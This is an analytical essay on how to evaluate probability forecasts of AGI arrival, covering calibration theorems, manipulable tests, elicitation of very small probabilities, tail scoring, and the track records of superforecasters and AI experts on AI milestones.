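A long record on independent questions would still not prove that a forecaster knows anything, as a series of theorems shows. The series began with *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), in which Dawid proved that forecasters who follow the rules of probability, and who learn each outcome before the next forecast, must assign probability 1 to being well calibrated in the long run. Dawid thought this was a problem for the view that following those rules is all we should ask of a forecaster, because forecasters who follow them can never take seriously the possibility that they are badly calibrated.

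Oakes (1985) showed that no set of starting beliefs can guarantee that a forecaster will be calibrated whatever happens. An opponent who controlled the weather and knew the forecaster's method could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so the forecasts would be badly miscalibrated forever. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) strengthens this result by showing that any such method fails on most possible sequences of outcomes, in a topological sense of "most".

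The opponent wins because the forecast is predictable. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), proved that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can be calibrated against any sequence at all. One method works roughly like this:

1. The forecaster uses only round numbers, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and keeps a record of how often it has rained after each.
2. After forecasts of 0% it can't have rained too rarely, and after forecasts of 100% it can't have rained too often. So unless some number already has a perfect record, in which case the forecaster uses it, there must be two neighbouring numbers, say 40% and 50%, where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one.
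3. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, with odds that depend on the size of the two errors.
4. If it rains, the record for 50% improves on average and the record for 40% gets worse. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. With the right odds, the gains and losses roughly cancel whatever the weather does, so the errors shrink as a share of the growing number of forecasts.

All the forecaster needs to know about the weather is whether it rained on earlier days. In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) recalls that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true".

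Hart's own proof is shorter but doesn't provide a method. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, calibration would be easy, since the forecaster could announce the actual chance of rain each day. A theorem about games with a finite number of moves then implies that one randomised strategy must do well against every opponent. Hart also shows that a thousand forecasts are enough to guarantee an average error of at most 10 percentage points, and a million are enough for one point. That is slow, and an error of 10 points is too large to be useful when checking forecasts of 1%.

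Other tests have the same weakness. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, call a test manipulable if an expert who knows nothing can choose a theory at random and be confident of passing whatever happens. They cite proofs that this is true of a very wide class of tests that use only the forecasts and the outcomes and rarely fail someone who knows the truth. The tester knows the verdict of a manipulable test before seeing any data, so there is little reason to run it.

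Popper's demand for theories that events can refute doesn't solve the problem either. In *Falsifiability* (2011), Olszewski and Sandroni imagine a tester who pays only for theories that rule something out, and fines the expert if that thing happens. The 2008 draft of the paper illustrates this with an urn that contains balls of up to 20 colours. The expert has to name a colour that can't come up when the tester draws one ball. An expert who has never looked in the urn can name one of the 20 colours at random, and the chance of being wrong is one in 20 whatever the urn contains. If the payment is large enough to attract an honest expert even when the urn holds all 20 colours and the expert has to name the rarest, it is also large enough to attract the ignorant one. Olszewski and Sandroni prove a similar result for theories about an endless series of events, where the ignorant expert can make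 the chance of refutation as small as he likes.

### What the theorems assume

The trick for passing a calibration test works only if the forecaster answers a long series of questions and learns each answer before moving on to the next. The forecaster must also know what the test is, and nobody who influences the outcomes may see the forecaster's random choices in advance. Someone who wrote down 50 AI forecasts in 2026 and is waiting until 2030 for the answers can't use the trick, so these results don't mean that AGI forecasters with good records are frauds.

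The more general theorems also depend on what the tester knows and how much data there is. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, examine two assumptions: that the tester knows nothing about how the outcomes arise, and that the data are finite. If only one assumption is dropped, an ignorant expert can still be sure of passing. But if the tester knows that the order of the outcomes doesn't matter and also has unlimited data, they show that there is a test an ignorant expert can't be sure of passing. They also point out that the theorems prove that cheating is possible without always showing how to do it.

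Olszewski and Sandroni found a test that works without such knowledge, but it requires the expert to provide a complete theory at the start, including what they would forecast after every possible sequence of events, even those that never happen. No AGI forecaster has published anything like that. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) are more optimistic about simpler tests because they assume that a real expert can learn more. They argue that falsifiability can then help to identify worthless theories.

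A much cruder way to get a good calibration table is to choose easy questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to 50 difficult events and only 35 happen. That is 70%, so the forecaster is badly overconfident. The forecaster then gives 90% to 200 nearly certain events, and 190 happen. The table now shows 225 events out of 250, or exactly 90%. People can do this without meaning to, by answering the questions they find comfortable.

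### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

To guard against this, someone other than the forecasters can choose the questions in advance and have several forecasters answer all of them. Nobody can then improve their record by adding easy questions, and an empty strategy like Jonas's becomes apparent when another forecaster does better.

The theorems also matter less when a tester can compare experts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test based on their reputations can identify which one, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. An ignorant expert can pass a calibration test by randomising, but can't match an expert who knows the probabilities. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, suggest checking each expert's calibration separately for each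 combination of forecasts. Suppose a tester takes all the questions on which Anna said 1% and Ben said 9%. If 9% of those events happened, Anna's forecasts were wrong on these questions, even if her 1% forecasts were well calibrated overall. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass this test whatever the others say, and one who doesn't will nearly always fail.

This only partly solves the problem for AGI forecasts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's guarantee assumes that one of the experts is right, and quite possibly nobody knows the chance of AGI by 2030. In that case the comparison can still show who was less wrong on the questions asked. But 30 benchmarks that follow the same trend don't count as 30 separate questions, and the organisers still have to choose questions relevant to AGI.

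### Borrowing a record for AGI

Whichever test we use, a forecaster's record will consist almost entirely of questions that aren't about AGI. Someone who gave a probability for AGI by the end of 2025 has one resolved forecast, if we accept that AGI hadn't arrived by then. Forecasts for 2023, 2024 and 2025 all resolved the same way for much the same reason, so together they provide little more evidence than one forecast. They could show that someone was much too confident in early AGI, but not that a 1% forecast was right.

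Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, doubt that calibration on other questions carries over to AGI. Someone may be well calibrated on a precise, short-term question, such as whether an AI system will score 90% on a certain exam by a certain date, and still be badly calibrated on the vaguer, longer-term question of when AI will match human intelligence. They also point out that AI researchers lack expertise in forecasting and superforecasters lack it in AI, and that we have no evidence about how to weigh one group against the other. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust both groups' forecasts of extinction, would give more weight to the superforecasters, because domain experts have done worse in past research. It isn't clear that this pattern holds for AGI.

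Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of specific timeline predictions as "low", and the robustness of the finding that many kinds of forecast have moved towards earlier dates as "high". But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. This weakens the case for the high rating, because forecasts that move together may be responding to one another, and forecasts that share an error aren't independent evidence.

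An essay from Cosmos Institute also argues against trusting a forecast because of the forecaster's record on other kinds of questions. If a superforecaster says that a ceasefire has a 17% chance, we can trust the number because the same person has said 17% about hundreds of other things, and about 17% of them happened. Forecasters earn such a record on questions that resolve soon, resemble past events, and let them learn from their mistakes. The essay concludes that this record is no evidence of how accurate their forecasts of human extinction are.

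### Does a number need a reference class?

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed version of this argument. They think a probability has no authority by itself and that forecasters can justify one to a sceptic in only a few ways.

A forecaster can estimate a probability from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing different past data might change the estimate by perhaps 20%, which is accurate enough for insurance. The choice is harder for political events. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations, with countries leaving international agreements, or with forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think the choice is much harder still for human extinction caused by AI, and that neither animal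 extinctions nor the Industrial Revolution is a useful comparison.

Another way is to use a model that people have good reason to trust, like the one astronomers use for asteroid impacts. Some models of AI progress assume that AGI will need about as much computation as the human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid model.

A forecaster who has neither can still appeal to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with the example of someone who has been very good at predicting elections and then announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We wouldn't start preparing for aliens, because elections are too different from alien landings for the record to count.

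Defenders of such forecasts have replied that people who refuse to give a number are still making a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible". Both statements leave open how large they think the risk is. Words like "negligible" also mean different things to different people, so they are harder to check than numbers.

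The defenders add that governments have to think about many dangers with no good reference class, such as nuclear escalation, and that a forecast can be useful without one because it changes with the news. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. They raised this to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Newspaper readers at the time saw some articles that expected an invasion and others that dismissed it, and had no easy way to combine them. We can also check who has repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and trust them less when they say it is about to stall.

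The reply is right that declining to give a number doesn't remove the uncertainty or the need to decide. A government that does nothing about AGI has acted as if the probability were low enough to ignore. This shows that we need some estimate, but not that any particular forecaster's estimate is good, however clearly it is stated. The Ukraine example is also a single event, and forecasters knew of many earlier wars and troop build-ups. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons therefore still applies, especially when a government wants to impose large burdens on people who disagree with the forecast.

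Their argument was about extinction, and much of it is weaker for AGI dates. Forecasters have plenty of related cases for AGI, including dozens of AI milestones with known dates, but it is hard to choose among them and to know whether the last steps to AGI will resemble the earlier ones. People will also be able to score forecasts of AGI, which nobody could do for extinction. The problem of measuring skill at rare events affects Anna's 1% and Bouchard's 0.1% much more than it affects Lifland and colleagues' 35–65%.

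Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this themselves. They say that forecasting AI milestones is "more achievable and meaningful", and that someone who has predicted past milestones well is likely to do well on future ones. But they worry that precise milestones may not matter. When they wrote in 2024, Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would reach "parity" with humans before 2040. They agreed with the forecast, but thought it meant little because the question defined parity by performance on university exams.

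Their objection to models is stronger. It is worth testing a model of AI progress on the milestones it predicts for next year. But passing those tests won't show that the model is right about the step from its last milestone to AGI, because there are no data on that step yet.

So a good record on AI questions should add some weight to an AGI forecast, but how much depends on the forecast. Suppose an onlooker is 80% confident that Anna's calibration carries over to AGI, and would otherwise put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 20%. The onlooker's probability should then be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%, almost five times Anna's 1%. With the same doubt about Ben, it would be 11.2%, only slightly above his 9%.

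## Why very small probabilities are hard to elicit and compare

An onlooker who trusts Anna's record still has to assume that she really believes 1%. That assumption isn't safe for very small probabilities, because the number people give can depend enormously on how they're asked.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute discovered this problem almost by accident, when it surveyed the public for a comparison with the XPT. It asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the tournament's medians as 6% for domain experts and 1% for superforecasters, so the graduates' answer seemed reasonable by comparison.

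In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". It first showed them ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer for extinction was now 1 in 15 million.

| Question to the public | Asked as a percentage | Asked as odds, with examples | First answer divided by second |
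|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction by 2100 caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The two answers in each format are fairly consistent with each other. AI accounts for 40% of the risk in the percentage answers and half of it in the odds. People seem to have had a fairly steady idea of AI's share of the risk, but hardly any idea of how large the total risk was.

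The smaller number is just as strange as the larger one, which is a reason to doubt that it was what people really believed. If the risk stayed constant at 1 in 15 million by 2100, humanity could expect to last over a billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. With the 5% answer, it could expect to last about 1,500 years. Most respondents probably had no number in mind and made one up to suit the question.

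Readers of the announcement offered two explanations. One was that we mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is "extremely unlikely but not impossible" says 1% or 2%, whereas we mostly see odds in connection with lotteries and lightning, where a million is an ordinary number. The other was that the examples accounted for most of the effect, since several of them were tiny probabilities. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. One reader proposed separating them by showing one group tiny probabilities written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group everyday odds, such as 1 in 6 for a die roll.

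Readers may also misread odds, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), by thinking that a 1 in 700 chance is greater than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the bigger number. If some respondents made the same mistake when choosing X, they would have written a larger number to express a larger risk. For probabilities below 1%, it may be clearer to give a frequency out of a fixed total, such as 3 in 10,000, and to state the same probability in more than one format.

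Morris (2023) acknowledges in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute, that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it far too much weight once asked to think about it, so asking the question changes the answer. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves about very small probabilities, and whether they can estimate them accurately in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. It was also trying out comparisons that ask people whether a risk is higher or lower than, for example, the risk of being struck by lightning.

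In a November 2025 comment on *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, one of LEAP's authors wrote that the panel included tests of framing and that the institute would share more about them. The author also thought it was a mistake to treat the survey result as an ordinary effect of wording, because measuring very low probabilities poses its own difficulties. This is a fair defence of LEAP, which mostly asks about events that are neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, but it doesn't help Anna.

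### What Anna might mean by 1%

Anna may mean that AGI by the end of 2030 is about as likely as drawing one particular ball from a bag of 100. Or she may think it very unlikely and have picked the smallest whole number on the scale. The XPT's superforecasters gave the same median, 1%, for the Bostrom question and for human extinction by 2100. They may have thought these very different events were equally probable, but I suspect "1%" was partly a way of saying "very unlikely" both times. However, their median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, so they were willing to go below 1%.

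The format may also explain part of the gap between forecasters. Bouchard gave odds ("1 in 1,000"), while the XPT's forecasts were percentages. This problem affects forecasts near the middle of the scale much less, because different wording could not make a 50% forecast a thousand times larger.

An employee of the institute said, in a personal comment on the announcement, that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the public. That seems likely, but as another commenter replied, an effect much weaker than a factor of 750,000 can still be huge. Suppose that asking for odds would have lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' 3% by a factor of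 10,000. The superforecasters would then have said about 1 in 260,000 and the experts about 1 in 330,000, which would have made the experts the less worried group.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* calculates that, excluding answers of zero, the lowest 5% of participants' forecasts of extinction caused by AI were below about 1.2 in 100 million a year, or roughly one in a million by 2100. The median expert's probability was about 30,000 times higher. Nobody knows how much of that difference comes from different beliefs about AI rather than different habits in using numbers.

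There is better evidence that good forecasters can distinguish finely between less extreme probabilities. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to examine whether precise probabilities are worth having. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasters could "consistently parse probabilities in almost any context", and that precision improved accuracy especially on very rare events such as mass atrocities. But the tournament's organisers chose questions whose answers experts had thought between 10% and 90% likely, so a "very rare" event there probably had a chance of a few per cent, not one in a million. The results therefore give some support for thinking that a superforecaster's 1% differs from their 5%, but very little for thinking that their 0.01% differs from their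 0.001%.

Ben can find out how firmly Anna holds her 1% by asking in several ways. He could ask whether AGI by 2030 is more or less likely than drawing the ace of spades from a full pack (about 2%), or drawing it twice in a row from two full packs (about 0.04%). He could also ask for a separate probability for each year, since four years at 1% each would come to almost 4%. If her answers range from 0.01% to 4%, he should give little weight to the difference between her 1% and somebody else's 0.1%.

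### Praising whoever predicted the surprise

People can still badly misjudge carefully stated probabilities if they look only at the cases where something dramatic happened. When they check forecasts only after a disaster, a forecaster does best by always predicting disaster. Lerch and colleagues call this "the forecaster's dilemma".

They demonstrated this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of two random numbers, one that a skilled forecaster could know in advance and another, usually larger, that nobody could know. The "perfect" forecaster predicted the first number. The "extremist" also knew the first number but added 2.5 to it in every forecast. A third forecaster knew neither number and always predicted the overall average, zero.

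| Forecaster | Mean squared error on all outcomes | Mean squared error on the highest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist was by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. Those outcomes averaged about 2.1, and they were so high mainly because the unknowable part happened to be large. The perfect forecaster couldn't foresee that, so its forecasts for those cases averaged only about 0.7. The extremist's forecasts averaged about 3.2, which was too high but slightly closer.

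Scoring probability forecasts only on the events that happened favours people who overestimate. Suppose there are 100 possible AI breakthroughs, each with a 5% chance of happening next year. Leo correctly says 5% for each, and Kira says 60% for each. Five of them happen. On those five, Kira's average Brier penalty is 0.16 and Leo's is 0.90, so Kira looks like the better forecaster. On all 100, her average is 0.35 and his is 0.05. A sceptic could bias the comparison the other way by counting only the 95 breakthroughs that didn't happen, which would give a perfect score to someone who said 0% for everything.

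When somebody becomes famous for predicting the latest AI surprise, we should ask what else they predicted and how confidently. The prediction counts in their favour, but it should be judged together with all their others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* follows this principle by examining forecasts on 38 questions that the organisers set in advance, rather than only those with surprising answers.

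Careful forecasters can suffer for the opposite reason. An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, and a court later convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter after a trial over the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A seismologist who had warned of disaster after every small tremor would have been safe from prosecution, but those warnings would have been of little use to the city.

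Forecasters who know that only extreme cases will count can also exploit the rule. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) gives the example of a weather agency comparing two systems for predicting heavy rain. If the agency scores only the hours with at least 20 mm of rain, a system does best by never forecasting less than 20 mm, because false alarms are not scored. If the agency instead scores only the hours for which System A forecast at least 20 mm, A's developers can avoid the comparison by lowering those forecasts to 19.9 mm.

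Taggart's solution is to score every case but split the penalty into parts, one of which depends mainly on performance at the extremes. Each part still rewards honest forecasts. With AGI dates, someone who cares most about arrival before the end of 2030 can add up the yearly Brier penalties through 2030 and ignore later years, whether or not AGI has arrived by then.

### What scores can't detect in the far tail

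A forecast can also cover a quantity, such as the damage in dollars from the worst AI accident of the next decade. The upper "tail" of that forecast covers extremely large losses. People who worry about catastrophes care mostly about how heavy the tail is, meaning how slowly the probability falls as the losses get larger. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no scoring rule rewards forecasters for getting this right.

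Their proof relies on the fact that an expected score is an average. Suppose forecasters must report whether losses have a "light" or a "heavy" tail, and that when all accidents come from one source, the correct report scores one point higher on average than the wrong one. Now suppose that 90% of accidents come from a source with a light tail and 10% from a source with a heavy one. The combined losses have a heavy tail, because nearly all of the largest losses come from the second source, however rarely it produces an accident. But saying "light" still scores higher on average, by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. Whatever the number of points, any rule that works in both single-source cases must have some mixture where the two reports tie, although only "heavy" is correct.

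Asking for the entire distribution of losses doesn't solve the problem either. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under any proper scoring rule, a forecast whose tail is completely different from the true one can have an expected score as close to the best possible as you like. For example, suppose the true chance of a loss above some level is 0.1%, and a forecaster who is right about everything else says 0.001%. This hundredfold underestimate increases the expected log penalty by only 0.0036. At a much higher level of loss, where the true chance is one in a million, the same hundredfold error increases the penalty by only 0.0000036, which makes it a thousand times harder to detect.

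Some statisticians had hoped to get around this with scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) point out that those rules have the same limitation, and prove that using a collection of scoring rules doesn't remove it. They suggest checking the calibration of the tail directly, by testing whether losses above some high level happened as often as the forecast implied and were as large as it implied. Both checks are necessary because a forecaster could be right about how often floods happen and wrong about how deep they are. Allen and colleagues tried the method on forecasts of rain and snow in Europe, where there are plenty of wet days, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes.

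These theorems don't show that Anna's 1% is untestable, because "AGI before the end of 2030" has only two possible outcomes and so has no tail. If the true chance of such an event is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% has an expected log penalty 0.014 higher than one who says 1%. This difference is small, but it doesn't shrink towards zero, and a scorer with enough independent questions could detect it. In a forecast of dates, the tail that the theorems concern is the very distant future. Two people might give identical probabilities for every year until 2300 and disagree about whether AGI could take another ten thousand years. No score would distinguish their forecasts well, but that limitation would matter to few people.

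### Taleb, Tetlock and the size of the loss

Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks that probabilities of yes-or-no events can be seriously misleading when losses are fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous losses can outweigh all the others combined. In 2022 he and several colleagues criticized the research on superforecasters for this reason. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Philip Tetlock, Lu and Barbara Mellers, quotes them as calling it a "masquerade" that tries to assess extreme risks through "sports-like 'tournaments'" instead of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations. Tetlock and Mellers had helped to run those tournaments.

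The size of a possible loss matters as well as its probability. Suppose forecasters correctly give a 1% chance to an AI accident that costs more than $1 billion. If the chance of exceeding a given loss falls with the cube of the loss, so that doubling the loss makes it eight times less likely, such an accident costs $1.5 billion on average, and the expected loss is 1% of that, or $15 million. If doubling the loss instead cuts the chance by slightly more than half (a power of 1.1 instead of 3), the average is $11 billion and the expected loss is $110 million. With a power of 1 or less, the average is infinite. The 1% forecast is correct and gets the same score in all these cases, but a government that knew only the 1% would not know how much to spend on prevention.

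Tetlock and colleagues reply that their tournaments were never meant to measure such things. The US intelligence agencies that sponsored the tournaments wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, such as whether Assad's government in Syria would fall in 2013. Tetlock and colleagues argue that dismissing this work because it doesn't predict catastrophes is like dismissing a way of improving people's eyesight by 30% because they still can't see predators miles away.

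They also separate skill at forecasting from the decision about when to raise the alarm. A government that wants to catch more real threats has to accept more false alarms, but better forecasters reduce the number. Their illustration uses hypothetical figures loosely based on tournament results:

| Forecasters | False alarm rate when catching 50% of real threats | When catching 84% | When catching 99% |
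|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 50% | 90% |
| Ordinary forecasters | 31% | 67% | 96% |

Tetlock and colleagues conclude that the two programmes complement each other, since theirs improves the forecasters while Taleb's concerns the threshold for raising the alarm. I think the last column supports Taleb more than they admit. Someone who can't accept missing even one threat in a hundred will raise the alarm almost constantly whichever group they listen to, so skill of this kind hardly helps.

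Their other argument is more convincing. Taleb and his colleagues accept that some warnings are frivolous, and say that their precautionary approach applies only to a limited class of systemic risks. But deciding that a warning is frivolous means judging that the harm is too improbable to act on. If nobody were allowed to make that judgement, anyone with a frightening enough story could stop any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. The mathematics of fat tails doesn't determine how improbable a story has to be before we can ignore it.

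Morris describes an argument from some supporters of precaution that if forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, we should treat the smaller number as if it were the larger one. A commenter replied that most of the errors are probably overestimates, because people who should say 0.000001% will often say 0.001%. The public's answers about extinction are consistent with that, but they don't show which of the two formats was more accurate.

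Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer. They also admit that nobody had tested the methods on extreme risks or knew how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping. They agree that such risks call for different tools, including forecasts of a whole range of outcomes and the log score.

The probability that AGI will arrive therefore can't settle how much to prepare, because it leaves out how good or bad the arrival would be. But a government also needs that probability to decide. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done if intelligence briefings in the autumn of 2019 had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, which is almost exactly the difference between Anna and Ben.

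## How accurate forecasts have been, over time and about AI

Forecasters have a long record on political questions that resolve within a year, but very little record on questions that take decades to resolve. Their scored forecasts about AI go back only about four years and include some large mistakes, most of them in the same direction.

### World politics

The best evidence that people can forecast well comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored in the 2010s. Five research teams competed, and after two years the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of the project's participants made on 344 questions over three years. The forecasters were overconfident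 by only about 3%, and mostly when they were surest of themselves. An hour of training halved their overconfidence for the following year. Among other things, the training taught people to ask how often such an event had happened in similar circumstances, and to average several opinions.

These forecasters worked in very good conditions, with clear questions, regular scores and forecasting years of only about nine months. The political experts in a study Philip Tetlock published in 2005 had no training and little timely feedback. According to Moore and colleagues, those experts were persistently overconfident, and people forecasting outside their own field were no less accurate than those forecasting within it. AGI forecasters also get little timely feedback.

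Tetlock had also asked some of his forecasters about events 10 and 25 years away. The last of those questions could be answered in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024). Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether national borders would change.

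| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 questions (12%) | 9 of 40 questions (23%) |
| Average Brier score of specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score of other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Increase in Brier score for each extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Typical error | Probabilities too high | Probabilities too low |

In forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead, specialists in nuclear proliferation easily beat a rule that gave every change a 0% chance. They also beat a rule that always gave the true overall frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over anyone else. As the forecasts extended further ahead, accuracy on borders declined two and a half times as fast as accuracy on proliferation.

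So forecasting decades ahead isn't hopeless, but this study gives little support to a forecast of AGI. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters "a sporting chance", and they could list plausible nuclear powers from known weapons programmes. There is no similar list of 21 AGI-like inventions from which a few will arrive. The answers were also coarse. Forecasters had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and were told to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. 65% of their answers were 0%. The study therefore can't distinguish a forecaster like Anna, who says 1%, from one who says 4%.

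A single event could also have changed the result. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

Most other long-range forecasts are harder to use. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that many were too imprecise to judge, and that even precise ones can become impossible to check if people stop collecting the relevant data. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and the experts' dates were similar to those of amateurs and to earlier predictions that had already failed. For much of the field's history, then, the obvious mistake was to expect AI too soon.

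### The first results from the XPT

The XPT's forecasters made the opposite mistake. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute published its analysis of them that September. The questions covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. On four of the AI questions, both groups had given low probabilities to what actually happened:

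| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%, so the result favours the experts' forecast by 3.7 to 1. A tester who used Gillies's rule with a 5% limit would reject the superforecasters' forecast and keep the experts'. But with 38 questions, even a perfect forecaster should expect about two results that had less than a 5% chance, so the gold medal alone would prove little. It is more worrying that all four results went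 the same way.

The superforecasters and the experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

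Superforecasters expected less change than the experts on both AI and climate, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Even the best and worst of the tournament's groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Subject knowledge and a proven forecasting record seem to have helped about equally. A sample of educated members of the public, who had neither, did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the level of someone in the bottom 3%.

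The typical XPT participant failed to beat two rules that need no expertise, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Tetlock's experts had also struggled to beat simple rules decades earlier. The rules were hard to beat in the XPT partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

This doesn't mean we should use either rule for AGI. Someone using the no-change rule would predict every year that AGI won't arrive, and would be right every year until it did. The trend rule needs something to extrapolate, such as a benchmark score, and someone still has to decide what score would amount to AGI.

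The participants' median answer was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. Taking the median helps because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. It can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, such as expecting AI to progress more slowly than it does.

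The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose views about the distant future to trust. It compared participants' scores with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. The results therefore don't support claims that the best forecasters are either more or less worried about long-term risk than the others. Luck affects scores on 38 questions quite a lot, however, so the comparison might have missed a weak relationship.

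### AI forecasts since 2025

LEAP, the institute's newer panel, began its first surveys in the summer of 2025, when everyone already knew about ChatGPT and its successors. The Olympiad result arrived during the first few weeks. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the 339 experts expected substantial progress, though much less than the leaders of AI companies did.

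Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, compared its forecasts and his own with events in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, and that AI experts did better but were still too slow. Some of the comparisons are striking:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
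|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Median LEAP expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd, well above the panel's average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | LEAP medians for the end of 2026: 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
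| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

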